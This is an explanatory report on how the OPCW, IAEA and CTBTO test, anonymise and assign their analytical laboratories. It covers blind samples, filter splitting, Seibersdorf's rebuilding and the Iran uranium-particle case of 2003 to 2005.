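The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) sets out which failures lead to suspension and which to loss of designation. It covers the separate scheme for samples such as blood and urine, which follows the 2000 guidelines but considers the last two tests instead of three. A laboratory is suspended if it receives a C, a D or two Bs in a row. It loses its designation if it reports a false positive, analyses a control sample wrongly, skips the yearly test, loses its accreditation, colludes with another participant or falsifies results. A suspended laboratory can also lose its designation if it does not regain full status.

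Four of the OPCW's 29 environmental laboratories were suspended in March 2026. The grades it published that month suggest they were one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Indian and Japanese laboratories had each received two Cs and then a B. The Polish laboratory had received a C in 2025. It took the 58th test as an unscored trial participant and identified all seven chemicals.

In September 2023 the OPCW listed 26 designated laboratories, one of them suspended. The list has since grown by three, but the number that could receive environmental samples was 25 on both dates. Romania's laboratory seems to have been the one suspended in 2023 as well. Its five grades from 2022 onwards were C, B, D, C and B, and it was still on the list in 2026. Suspension can evidently last for years, so the number of designated laboratories is a poor guide to the network's capacity.

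Testing also takes up laboratories' time and money. For biomedical tests, the secretariat provides the samples for free, but the laboratory or its government pays for the analysis. The busiest laboratories had to take the yearly test on top of their real work for the OPCW, which the member states recognised as a significant burden. Since 2016, under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory can earn an A in the next test through good work on real samples. It must have identified the chemicals in the control samples, and the real samples must have taken at least as much work as a test would. Laboratories in Belgium, France and Germany received an A for the 58th test without taking part, presumably under this rule.

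### Blind samples and reference particles at the IAEA

The IAEA mixes blind test samples in with the real swipes it sends to its network, according to its *Swipe Check*. All swipes reach the laboratories without the name of the country or place they came from, so a test swipe is easier to pass off as real. The analyst measures the test swipe like any other, and the agency compares the result with its own standards.

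A convincing blind sample must have exactly known contents. This is fairly easy for bulk analysis, which can be tested with a measured amount of dissolved uranium on a cloth. Particle analysis is harder to test because every grain must have a known size and isotopic composition. This is why the IAEA put so much effort into reference particles like Jülich's, which let the agency test laboratories with grains whose composition only it knows.

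Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which has analysed environmental samples for the agency since 1998, also makes such particles. Brim (2023), in *PNNL Qualified to Produce Microparticles for IAEA*, reports that the laboratory began this work in 2017, that in 2019 it delivered the first set that met the agency's specifications, and that the IAEA later qualified it as a producer. With several producers, the agency depends less on any one of them.

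Laboratories in the network also take part in comparison exercises that other bodies run. In *NUSIMEP-7*, participants measured the ratios of uranium isotopes in particles, and the organisers judged their results against certified values from an independent source. Many comparisons use the average of the participants' results instead. This is cheaper, but if most of the laboratories share an error, the average includes it, and the few that measured correctly look wrong.

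The French body CETAMA organises EQRAIN, which compares laboratories' measurements of nuclear material. The Central Analytical Laboratory in the Czech Republic, an IAEA contractor, ranked second of 26 laboratories for accuracy in 2007–2009 and in the top third of 31 laboratories and methods in 2013–2015. These rankings let a laboratory compare itself with its peers, but only every few years.

The OPCW has its own blind check for real samples. A designated laboratory receives three containers, which hold the real sample, a control with known chemicals and a blank, and the labels don't show which is which. In the official tests, the labels identify the contents. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* is a mock report in which staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried out how they would report their results if the labels in those tests didn't identify the contents either.

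### What an announced test misses

Laboratories know the test is coming and prepare for it. In Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, Armando Alcaraz, who leads Livermore's work for the OPCW, says his colleagues become "a little anxious" as the test nears and start preparing their instruments and control samples. In Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), a scientist at the British defence laboratory describes working weekends and long hours to finish within the 15 days allowed. The results are therefore a fair measure of what these laboratories can do at their best, but may overstate how well they perform in routine work.

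People in other fields have worried about this for longer. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes two reasons a laboratory may do better on a test it knows about than in its daily work. First, it may measure a test sample several times and report the mean, although a real sample usually gets a single measurement. The mean of four readings has about half the random error of one. Second, people tend to behave differently when they know somebody is assessing them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Some laboratories reportedly stop all other work during a test, although the evidence for that is anecdotal.

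Forensic scientists have the same problem with the tests that accredited crime laboratories must take. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) notes that the packaging and paperwork of these tests differ from those of ordinary casework, and that accuracy rates may be inflated because analysts know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore added blind samples to its yearly tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the center's staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the fake cases would look real. A blind case also tests the stages before and after the measurement, such as the handling of evidence when it arrives.

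A test can also be too easy to reveal differences between laboratories. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) argues that a proficiency test needs questions of varying difficulty to separate the best performers from the worst. The OPCW's 58th test did well by this measure, with grades from A to D. The CTBTO's 95% pass rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nearly all the laboratories are excellent or that even a mediocre one can easily pass.

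The effect of announcing a test depends on how laboratories handle real samples. A designated laboratory that receives samples from an alleged chemical attack will probably work through weekends, as it would during a test, so the OPCW's test may imitate real work quite well. An IAEA swipe is one of hundreds in a year, and an analyst may give it no special care, so blind samples are most useful for this kind of work.

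The CTBTO has less opportunity to check its laboratories blind, because its yearly test is announced and most of the samples they receive are routine. The closest thing to a blind check is probably the comparison of laboratory and station results, because a laboratory that measured badly would eventually disagree with many stations at once. But each laboratory received only about 17 routine comparison samples a year in 2023 and 2024, and the stations' measurements have errors of their own, so a small bias could take years to show.

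## How samples are made anonymous, divided and assigned

An accurate laboratory may still be the wrong choice for a particular sample, for instance if its analysts know the sample comes from a hostile country or if the inspected government chose the laboratory. Treaty secretariats therefore control how much a laboratory learns about a sample and who chooses the laboratory. The IAEA relies heavily on hiding the sample's origin, the CTBTO on a random draw, and the OPCW on giving the same sample to two laboratories that work separately.

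### An IAEA swipe, from the wall to the report

A sampling kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths and bags for them. Inspectors usually work in pairs, so that one can handle the cloths while the other handles labels and notes. Before they start, they take a check swipe of their own clothing. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* lists "pre-inspection check samples" among the contents of the kit. An inspector who spent the previous week in an enrichment plant in another country may still carry particles from it. If particles on the wall match those on the inspector's clothing, the inspected state can plausibly argue that the inspector brought them in.

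The inspectors wipe surfaces in several parts of the plant and put the bagged cloths and the paperwork in a larger bag. They take it to Seibersdorf or send it by secure transport. Staff there give each cloth a code that hides the country and the site, and screen it for radioactivity and its main chemical elements. Screening presumably also protects the network, since one heavily contaminated cloth could spoil a room where analysts look for a trillionth of a gram.

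The agency then assigns the cloths to laboratories. Every swipe undergoes particle analysis, and many also undergo bulk analysis in a separate laboratory, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. Two laboratories often work on material from the same place but measure different things. If the bulk laboratory reports highly enriched uranium and the particle laboratory finds only grains of natural uranium, one of them has probably missed something, but the comparison would not reveal smaller errors. Inspectors wipe each surface several times, so the agency can also send two cloths from one spot to two laboratories for the same analysis.

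Each laboratory enters its results in a secure database. IAEA analysts, who know which plant each code stands for, compare the results with the state's declaration and write an evaluation report. A State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists then considers that report along with everything else the agency knows about the country. The agency presents the findings in its yearly Safeguards Implementation Report.

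The laboratory therefore doesn't know which country a sample came from, and it never needs to see the country's declaration. Uranium enriched to 20% may be what a plant said it was making, or it may be evidence of undeclared work, and the analyst can't tell which. An analyst who wanted to harm or protect a certain country would not know which sample's result to falsify, or which false result would look incriminating. But the analyst also can't tell when a result is surprising enough to deserve a second measurement, so IAEA staff have to notice that and ask for one. Those staff know the country from the start, so the code doesn't prevent bias in their evaluation.

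### What the uranium gives away

Coding the label does not hide what the material on the cloth reveals about its source. Particle analysis shows how enriched the uranium is, whether it has been in a reactor, which process produced it and how old it is. The agency learned how revealing this can be in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors wiped cotton towels over items from a bombed nuclear plant. According to the IAEA, the towels carried uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, and inspectors could work out the plant's history from them. An analyst in a network laboratory can make the same kind of inference from a coded sample.

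Whether the analyst can also name the country depends on how many places the sample could have come from. By 2021 the agency had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. A few grains of natural uranium could have come from many of them. The cloths from Fordow in January 2023 were much easier to trace because they carried particles enriched to more than 60%. Iran was then the only state without nuclear weapons known to enrich that far, and newspapers had reported this for almost two years.

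Such a guess remains uncertain, partly because the IAEA mixes blind test swipes with the real ones, so an analyst who finds something extraordinary may be looking at a test. This only works if the agency can make test swipes that resemble the most alarming real ones. It probably can, since Jülich has made reference particles from uranium enriched to 90%. Still, anonymity seems to protect politically sensitive samples less well than ordinary ones. For sensitive samples, analysis by a second laboratory in another country matters more than the code.

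### A filter cut in two

The CTBTO does much less to hide where its samples come from. It shares its station data with all signatory states, so a laboratory could probably find out from its own government which station had detected something suspicious. The protection comes from how the secretariat chooses the laboratories.

If a station's daily reading shows several fission products and the data centre in Vienna places the sample at level 5, station staff cut the filter in half. They send one half to the nearest certified laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random, according to Nizamska and colleagues. Under the draft operational manual, as described in *Constraints from Transport Times and Minimum Detectable Activity* (Buhmann, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2017), "nearest" means nearest in transport time, the laboratory must be available, and an algorithm at the secretariat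 makes the random choice.

Distance matters because the evidence decays on the way. If the radioactivity is spread evenly over the filter, one half contains this share of the original activity after t days, where T is the isotope's half-life in days:

share = ½ × 2^(−t/T)

The table applies the formula to a half that reaches a detector after seven days.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share of the original activity left in one half after 7 days |
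|---|---|---|
| Iodine-133 | 20.8 hours | 0.2% |
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.7 days | 8% |
| Iodine-131 | 8.0 days | 27% |
| Barium-140 | 12.8 days | 34% |
| Tellurium-129m | 33.6 days | 43% |

Laboratories have more sensitive detectors than stations, which makes up for some of the loss. But Buhmann and colleagues found that sensitivity varied between laboratories by up to a factor of ten, and that faint traces of the shortest-lived isotopes would almost never reach a laboratory in time. They recommend choosing laboratories by transport time and sensitivity for iodine-131 and molybdenum-99, and consider a random choice good enough for longer-lived isotopes.

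Their proposal would increase detections, but it would also make the choice of laboratories predictable. A given station would send its filters to the same two laboratories nearly every time, so a government planning a secret test would know which laboratories' results could expose it. A random draw prevents that. The secretariat could perhaps get most of both benefits by drawing at random from the four or five fastest laboratories.

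The weakest point may be the cutting, because the station operator, usually an institute of the host country, cuts the filter and then packs and posts both halves. A government could order the operator to swap the filter for a clean one, but the station would already have sent Vienna a gamma-ray reading of the whole filter, and two clean halves would not match it.

Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the laboratories send their results to the data centre, and the states use the data to judge compliance (CTBTO, 2025). The treaty thus separates measuring from judging even more sharply than the IAEA does.

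### The right to rule out laboratories

The host of a station may exclude up to 25% of the certified laboratories from the draw for a sample. With fourteen certified laboratories, that means three at most.

The rule protects a government that does not trust a rival's laboratory to report honestly, or that does not want a rival to handle material from its territory. Without the rule, some governments might have refused to host a station. Russia, for example, could rule out the laboratories of three NATO countries. But six NATO countries have a laboratory on the treaty's list, and at least four of the six are certified, so at least one NATO laboratory would remain eligible.

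A guilty government could, however, use the right to rule out laboratories to improve its odds. Suppose three of the fourteen laboratories are friendly to it, and one of those is the nearest and so gets the first half of the filter. If the government can't rule out any laboratories, the other half goes to one of the remaining thirteen, two of which are friendly, so the chance that friendly laboratories get both halves is 2 in 13, or 15%. Ruling out three unfriendly laboratories raises the chance to 2 in 10, or 20%. Ruling out seven would raise it to 33%, and ruling out eleven would make it certain.

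A limit of 25% therefore gives a cheating state only a small advantage. The advantage grows as the pool shrinks, and the secretariat also shrinks the pool by leaving out laboratories that have failed a proficiency test or have no working detector. The rule apparently covers both halves, so a host could also exclude the nearest laboratory and lengthen the journey by a few days.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no sample taken on American soil may leave the country for analysis. The OPCW would therefore have to send both portions of such a sample to American laboratories, and matching results from them would not convince anyone who already distrusted the United States.

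### When two laboratories disagree

The OPCW sends samples for off-site analysis to at least two laboratories. Using a second laboratory guards against one laboratory's mistakes and, if it is in another country, against one government's influence. According to an OPCW poster from about 2014, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions at the site. They analyze two there and set five aside for outside laboratories. The inspected state gets the remaining portion, so it can check the OPCW's result by commissioning its own analysis.

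The OPCW used two laboratories on each of two occasions in 2025, when Ukraine asked it to examine samples from the front line. For the earlier report, issued in February (OPCW, 2025), Ukrainian investigators collected four spent gas grenades, three soil samples and two plant samples. The OPCW's own laboratory prepared and divided the samples while Ukrainian observers watched. The director-general chose two designated laboratories, which worked separately. Both found CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans as a weapon of war, in all four grenades.

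One laboratory reported nothing relevant in the soil under two of the grenades, while the other reported CS and the explosives HMX and RDX. In March, the OPCW (2025) printed the two results side by side in a corrected table, under the headings "Laboratory 1" and "Laboratory 2". The table corrected the February text, which had named a breakdown product of CS where the laboratory had reported CS itself.

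The February report's summary does not mention the disagreement and lists this soil among the samples that contained CS or its breakdown products. Including it is defensible, because CS may be spread unevenly through soil and a laboratory that finds nothing may have a less sensitive method. But anyone who reads only the summary will think the evidence for that sample is as strong as for the grenades.

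Two of the nine samples that Ukraine supplied to the OPCW were controls, which investigators had collected 5 and 20 metres away from the grenades. Neither laboratory found anything relevant in them, which makes it unlikely that CS was all over the area or got into the samples during handling. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples* (2025) incorrectly reported that the OPCW found CS in all nine samples, but correctly reported that the OPCW had not said who used the gas.

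The same procedure led to a similar result in June, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025). Russia objected that only Ukrainians had collected the samples, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Using two laboratories does not resolve that objection, because both analyse whatever samples they receive. To check the samples' history, OPCW staff inspected the seals, compared several video recordings of the sampling and interviewed witnesses.

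Many disagreements come from differences in sensitivity. In a 2003 trial, the OPCW sent portions of one liquid to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States, along with the usual control and blank. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) reports that all three found the same banned chemical, and that one found another after concentrating the sample considerably. The secretariat reviewed the laboratories' methods and judged the results consistent.

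At the CTBTO, laboratories often fail to detect isotopes that a station detected. Between July 2007 and April 2015, the stations detected 521 isotopes of interest in 161 level 5 samples. Buhmann and colleagues count 125 that at least one laboratory did not detect, including 74 that neither detected. One careless laboratory can't explain those 74, but decay in transit or a mistake at the station could. In the other 51 cases, only one laboratory failed to detect the isotope, and a less sensitive detector, a longer journey or an uneven filter is as likely a cause as an error.

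When the two halves of a filter give different results, CTBTO staff can compare both with the station's reading of the whole filter. Counting gamma rays does not use up the material, so a laboratory can also measure its half again while enough of the isotopes remain.

Like the IAEA, the OPCW gives samples new codes before sending them out, but it also keeps secret which laboratories worked on which case, and all of the laboratories have signed confidentiality agreements. This secrecy makes it harder for a government to pressure a laboratory or retaliate against it. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the two laboratories were in countries with different loyalties, so they have to trust the director-general's choice.

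### Samples that do not arrive

These steps are wasted if the parcel gets lost. The CTBTO's laboratories had to cancel 46 analyses in 2023 and 2024, about 7% of the planned particle analyses if all 46 were of particle samples. Nizamska and colleagues list lost parcels, customs, faulty detectors, slow shipping and, until May 2023, COVID-19 restrictions as causes.

Losing a filter from a routine check matters little because the station makes another one the next day, but a level 5 filter cannot be replaced. If each half independently had a 7% risk of being lost, about one filter in seven would lose at least one half, and about one in 180 would lose both. The real risk of losing both is probably higher, since both halves leave from the same station, and a country with no working postal service can't send either. Stations sometimes practise by treating a routine sample as a high-priority one,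 which should reveal such problems before they affect a real high-priority sample.

The OPCW sends an escort with its samples, but the 2003 trial showed that this does not prevent delays. Airlines and individual pilots may refuse to carry such cargo. No suitable flight from Singapore to the Netherlands was available, so the sample went to Luxembourg and continued by road. Bad weather held up the British portion overnight at the port of Harwich. The American portion waited three days because an airport clearance had not reached the airline, which flew to Los Angeles only twice a week. All three portions arrived within a week of leaving the OPCW's laboratory, which is acceptable for a stable chemical but would be far too long for a filter with iodine-133 on it.

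## What the IAEA keeps in its own laboratories at Seibersdorf

Every swipe an IAEA inspector takes goes to Seibersdorf before any outside laboratory, and nearly all samples of declared nuclear material stay there. The OPCW also has its own laboratory but sends samples for off-site analysis to national laboratories. The CTBTO owns none of the laboratories listed in its treaty and buys every analysis. These differences seem to come mainly from history, money and the kind of sample each organisation collects.

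### Two laboratories for two kinds of sample

The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory (SAL) consists of the Nuclear Material Laboratory and the Environmental Sample Laboratory. Staff at the Nuclear Material Laboratory measure samples from declared stock, such as uranium, plutonium, diluted solutions of dissolved spent fuel and highly radioactive liquid waste. They determine how much uranium or plutonium each sample contains and in what mix of isotopes. The IAEA (2012) put the workload at about 600 such samples a year.

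The Environmental Sample Laboratory is a large clean-room facility where staff measure amounts of uranium or plutonium between a billionth and a quadrillionth of a gram. They work in separate rooms from colleagues who handle dissolved spent fuel, because traces of that fuel could contaminate their samples. Since 2011 they have had a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, which fires ions at a single grain to knock atoms loose, then sorts those atoms by mass to determine the grain's isotopic composition.

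Balsley and colleagues report that the SAL can handle at most 20% of the agency's environmental samples. The agency has had its own laboratory for nuclear material since 1976 but began environmental sampling only in the mid-1990s. By then several governments presumably had laboratories that could do the work, some of them left over from weapons programmes, so the agency had less reason to build a large one.

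### Work that stays at the centre

Even when an outside laboratory makes the measurement, IAEA staff do much of the work around it. They prepare kits, train inspectors to take swipes without carrying contamination between places, code and screen the swipes, choose the laboratories and arrange transport. They also set accuracy goals, send out blind samples, run regular comparison exercises across the network, and time each stage to find delays.

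A secretariat without a laboratory can do much of this, as the CTBTO's does, but preparing clean kits and screening unknown swipes require clean rooms and instruments. Having its own analysts do the same measurements also helps a secretariat judge whether an outside laboratory's explanation of an odd result is plausible.

The drawback is that the SAL belongs to the network, so the agency is testing its own staff. The Nuclear Material Laboratory therefore also takes part in comparison programmes outside the agency.

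### The CTBTO's neighbour and the OPCW's laboratory

The CTBTO's Austrian laboratory, which Rozmaric and colleagues list under the company Seibersdorf Labor GmbH, is easy to mistake for the IAEA's. This is probably partly because the IAEA's old safeguards laboratory stood on the campus of the Austrian Institute of Technology, across a wall from the new one.

Because the CTBTO pays for each analysis, it has no laboratory building to maintain, and in a quiet month it pays for very little analysis. But it depends on the laboratories it supervises. If two of them disagree, it can't repeat the measurement in a laboratory of its own.

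The OPCW opened its laboratory in 1996, in rented premises in Rijswijk, outside The Hague. According to the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*, the laboratory at first mainly supported the destruction of chemical weapons and routine inspections of industry. Investigations and training then took up more of its time, and the building had no room to expand. The staff presented the case for a new one to member states in November 2017.

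The new centre opened on 12 May 2023, 12 kilometres from the organisation's headquarters. It has 5,700 square metres of floor space (OPCW, 2023) and houses a laboratory and training facilities. Its staff prepare and divide samples for the designated laboratories, as they did with the grenades and soil from Ukraine. The OPCW therefore controls each sample until it is divided, and leaves national laboratories to make any findings that might implicate a government.

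### A laboratory inside a Japanese plant

The IAEA has a third laboratory for nuclear material, at Rokkasho in northern Japan. The plant there is meant to separate plutonium from up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% error in the accounts would be 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs, so inspectors would need many accurate results quickly.

The agency and Japan have jointly operated the On-Site Laboratory inside the plant since 2005, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). Most samples travel there automatically from points set by IAEA inspectors. The Japanese staff come from the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that carries out inspections for the government. The NMCC says that it and the IAEA analyse samples independently and draw their own conclusions, but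 the regulator says they analyse samples "jointly or independently". If some of the work is joint, the agency relies partly on the inspected state's staff for those samples.

The European Union already had laboratories of this kind at its own reprocessing plants. Its research centre helped to set up the one at Rokkasho, then the only one outside the EU (CORDIS, *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary*). Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, had a laboratory at Sellafield in Britain that could deliver results within 48 hours (Nuclear Engineering International, *Euratom opens UK laboratory*). Plutonium analysis at Seibersdorf took 35 days even after the rebuilding. The two figures may not cover the same steps, but the difference is large enough to explain why inspectors want a laboratory on site.

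The workload of such a laboratory depends on the plant around it. The one at Rokkasho could handle 350 samples a year with the plant in full operation, but in 2012 it was receiving about 80. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated delays, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). The IAEA and Japan have maintained the laboratory for two decades, but it has never received its full workload.

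The shared on-site laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant would also be hard to replace. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, explain that a running plant would produce too many samples to ship elsewhere. All three work for Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which operates the plant and plans to analyse the inspectors' samples in its own laboratory if the shared one fails. The inspected company would then be measuring the samples meant to check its accounts. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating the samples and procedures would be a challenge.

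### What the rebuilding cost

By 2009 the IAEA's main safeguards laboratory was more than thirty years old, and the agency began a project called ECAS to replace it. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) describes the project as the largest capital investment in the agency's history. Builders finished an extension for environmental samples in 2011 and the Nuclear Material Laboratory in 2013. Staff then moved the work out of the old building over two years without interrupting it, and the new laboratory received its operating authorisation in December 2015.

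| Stage of the project | Cost of the project | Money still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking for the Nuclear Material Laboratory, 2011 | Target of €65.9 million | About €22 million |
| Opening of the building, 2013 | Ceiling of €80.8 million | About €8.9 million |
| Completion, 2015 | €77.2 million spent | None reported |

The IAEA says it completed the project on time and on budget. The final cost stayed within the budget ceiling but was 17% above the 2011 target. Yukiya Amano, then director general, had described that target as covering the minimum the laboratories needed, so some of the increase may reflect added work.

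Eighteen member states gave €56.1 million of the total, or 73%, and the rest presumably came from the regular budget. Because the IAEA relied on donations, it had to start before it had raised all the money. When Amano opened the new building in 2013, he said that much of the infrastructure for operating it safely, including security, still had to be funded and built (IAEA).

The money bought faster work. Analysis times fell from 55 to 35 days for plutonium and from 20 to 15 days for uranium, and the agency expected capacity for nuclear material to rise by more than half. The IAEA also reports a more than tenfold gain in accuracy, from 5,000 particles per sample to 60,000. That is really a gain in the number of grains examined, which matters most when the telling grain is rare. If a share p of the grains is highly enriched and the laboratory examines n of them at random, its chance of finding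 at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With one enriched grain in 20,000, examining 5,000 grains gives a 22% chance of finding one, and examining 60,000 gives 95%.

The OPCW paid for its new centre entirely with voluntary contributions, on a budget of €33.5 million. The EU and its member states gave €16.2 million, almost half, according to *Building Resilience Against Future Chemical Weapons Threats* (2023), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The United States gave about $7 million and Canada about €6.6 million. China gave $30,000, less than the €35,000 from individuals, and Russia does not appear in the OPCW's table of donors. Neither country was among the donors Amano thanked in 2013.

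Paying for a building does not give a donor control over the results, but a government that wanted to reject a finding could point out that its rivals had paid for the laboratory. The IAEA can reply that China and Russia have their own laboratories in its network, and the OPCW can reply that both countries have laboratories among those it has designated.

### A month longer than in 2019

The rebuilding did not solve the shortage of capacity to process environmental samples. Balsley and colleagues report that the number collected each year rose from about 300 to about 600 over the decade to 2024. An average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the outside laboratories could not handle more.

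The starting figure is uncertain. The agency was already receiving over 400 swipe samples a year in 2012, which would make the increase closer to 50% than 100%, although the two figures may count different things. The network also grew from 18 outside laboratories in 2012 to 25 in 2024, but several of the new ones do other work, such as making reference particles, so the total is a poor measure of capacity for swipes.

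If the SAL takes 20% of 600 samples a year, at least 480 remain for outside laboratories. Every swipe needs particle analysis, which nine of those laboratories could do in January 2022, so each would receive about 53 samples a year, or one a week. That is a heavy load for a national institute with other customers, especially if its one suitable instrument breaks down.

At 50 samples a month, the extra month means about 50 more samples are in the system at any time. If that backlog built up over the five years from 2019, the laboratories fell behind by about ten samples a year, less than 2% of the intake. One or two more laboratories might close this small gap. But a network with no spare capacity would also have trouble with a surge, for instance if inspectors returned to Iran and brought back hundreds of swipes.

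The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists the shortage among the agency's 17 highest priorities for outside support. The agency asks states to replace critical instruments in time, to get more capacity out of existing laboratories and to help qualify new ones. The spectrometer that entered service at Seibersdorf in 2011 has been in use for fifteen years, if the agency has not retired it.

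The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements depend heavily on donations, many of them in kind. The agency now wants some donors to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, including laboratories, and is considering a fund that private companies could pay into. The fund would need strict rules because companies run many of the plants the agency inspects.

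### Building at the centre or sending samples out

The agency could instead expand its own laboratory. Building the extension for environmental samples took less than 18 months, while an outside laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify. The construction time excludes design, instruments and recruitment, but the comparison still shows that adding outside capacity isn't always quicker. The agency can also decide which samples its own analysts handle first, whereas it can only ask a national institute to hurry.

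The drawback is the cost. If the new buildings last 39 years, as the old laboratory did, the €77 million comes to about €2 million a year. With some 600 nuclear material samples and 120 environmental samples a year, that is roughly €2,750 per sample before anyone is paid to analyse it. An outside laboratory spreads such costs across all its customers. A central laboratory also has to be large enough for its busiest months, and spare capacity can become expensive if the expected samples never come, as happened at Rokkasho.

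Concentrating the work in one place is also risky. The 17 priorities include being able to recover from the physical loss of critical infrastructure. If a fire closed the Environmental Sample Laboratory, the outside laboratories could still analyse swipes, but the agency would have to find somewhere else to receive and screen them. The agency depends more on Seibersdorf for nuclear material, because only three outside laboratories could analyse it in January 2022.

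The IAEA's division of labour supports trust in its results better than its origins would suggest. Each nuclear material sample can be checked against the plant operator's own measurement of the declared material. If Seibersdorf were consistently wrong, its results would disagree with those of operators in many countries at once. Environmental samples have no such figure, because states do not declare the particles on a plant's walls. If only one laboratory analysed them, there would be nothing to check its results against, so the agency most needs analysts in other countries for these samples.

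## What protects the laboratories from their own governments

Analysts in other countries mostly work for governments too, and some of their employers build nuclear weapons. Britain's laboratory on the test ban treaty's list belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads. France's belongs to the atomic energy commission (CEA), which designs French warheads. Rozmaric and colleagues list the operators as a defence ministry service in Russia, a Beijing laboratory in China, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy site, in the United States. The IAEA's network also has laboratories in Russia, China and the United States.

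The IAEA and the CTBTO would probably have almost no laboratories if they admitted only those without government ties. Few people learn to detect a trillionth of a gram of plutonium without state funding, and weapons programmes were among the first to provide it.

### Independence without independent owners

The independence of these laboratories therefore depends on procedure. The CTBTO's contracts make its laboratories responsible for the impartiality and confidentiality of all their work for the organisation, and the OPCW's laboratories sign confidentiality agreements. These duties are weak on their own, because the director of a defence laboratory still answers to a minister, and no official at either organisation could stop the minister from giving an order.

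If a government ordered its laboratory to report a false result, other procedures would limit the effect. Coded sample labels make it hard for the laboratory to know which false result would help its government, and a second laboratory abroad makes a false result easy to notice. The secretariat also bases its final judgement on more than one report.

Proficiency tests and the threat of suspension help less than one might expect, because a laboratory that earns an A in every test can still lie about the one sample its government cares about. Only a second measurement is likely to catch that. These rules help protect results, but none of them protects a chemist who refuses to falsify one.

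A network laboratory is also free to work on its own government's accusations. In a letter to the United Nations, Russia (2024) accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin, hydrogen cyanide and riot control agents. Its evidence came partly from a defence ministry laboratory, Research Centre No. 27, which the letter describes as certified by the OPCW. Designation shows that a laboratory can identify such chemicals, but its work for its own ministry is not an OPCW finding, because the OPCW did not choose the laboratory, code the samples or send a portion to anyone else.

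### Uranium particles in Iran, 2003 to 2005

The IAEA faced an early test of these procedures when its inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran. They had asked to see the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, where Iran had built centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran denied them access in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples in March. It moved the equipment elsewhere and renovated part of the site before the inspectors could take samples in August. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

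By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples at Kalaye and other places where Iran had made or kept centrifuge parts. Analysts found particles that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. Iran replied that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges and that the particles had arrived on imported parts. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes where the more highly enriched particles were found.

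| Uranium-235 in the particles | Where the inspectors found them |
|---|---|
| About 36% | Mainly one room at Kalaye, and balancing machines that had stood in the workshop |
| About 54% | Imported parts and rotors built with them, some spots at Kalaye, and a pilot plant at Natanz |
| Up to about 70% | Imported parts, Kalaye and the balancing machines |

Several details favoured Iran. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had taken the sample containing the particles from the Natanz plant before the plant started operating. The samples with the highest enrichment also contained practically no depleted uranium. A centrifuge splits uranium into an enriched stream and a depleted one, so a workshop that had produced uranium enriched to 70% should have had depleted particles as well.

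Other details did not fit Iran's account. The 36% particles were concentrated in one room, and information from the country that had supplied most of the parts suggested that some of the highly enriched particles came from somewhere else. The agency concluded that its data tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of much of the contamination, but it kept investigating other explanations, including secret enrichment in Iran.

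The agency needed grains from the suspected source for comparison. A laboratory can determine that a grain is 54% uranium-235 without learning whose centrifuge made it, and more precise measurement of the same grains could not have settled this. The agency asked to take its own samples at the suspected source instead of relying on the supplier's figures. In September 2005, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* reported good progress, thanks to Pakistan's active co-operation. The results still tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles.

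The United States had alleged that Iran made the uranium, according to the Associated Press' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (2005). American analysts were already working on the IAEA's environmental samples, but the result contradicted Washington's allegation. This is some of the best evidence that the procedures work, although it is only one case. Because the IAEA used both coded labels and multiple laboratories, it is also impossible to tell which rule was responsible.

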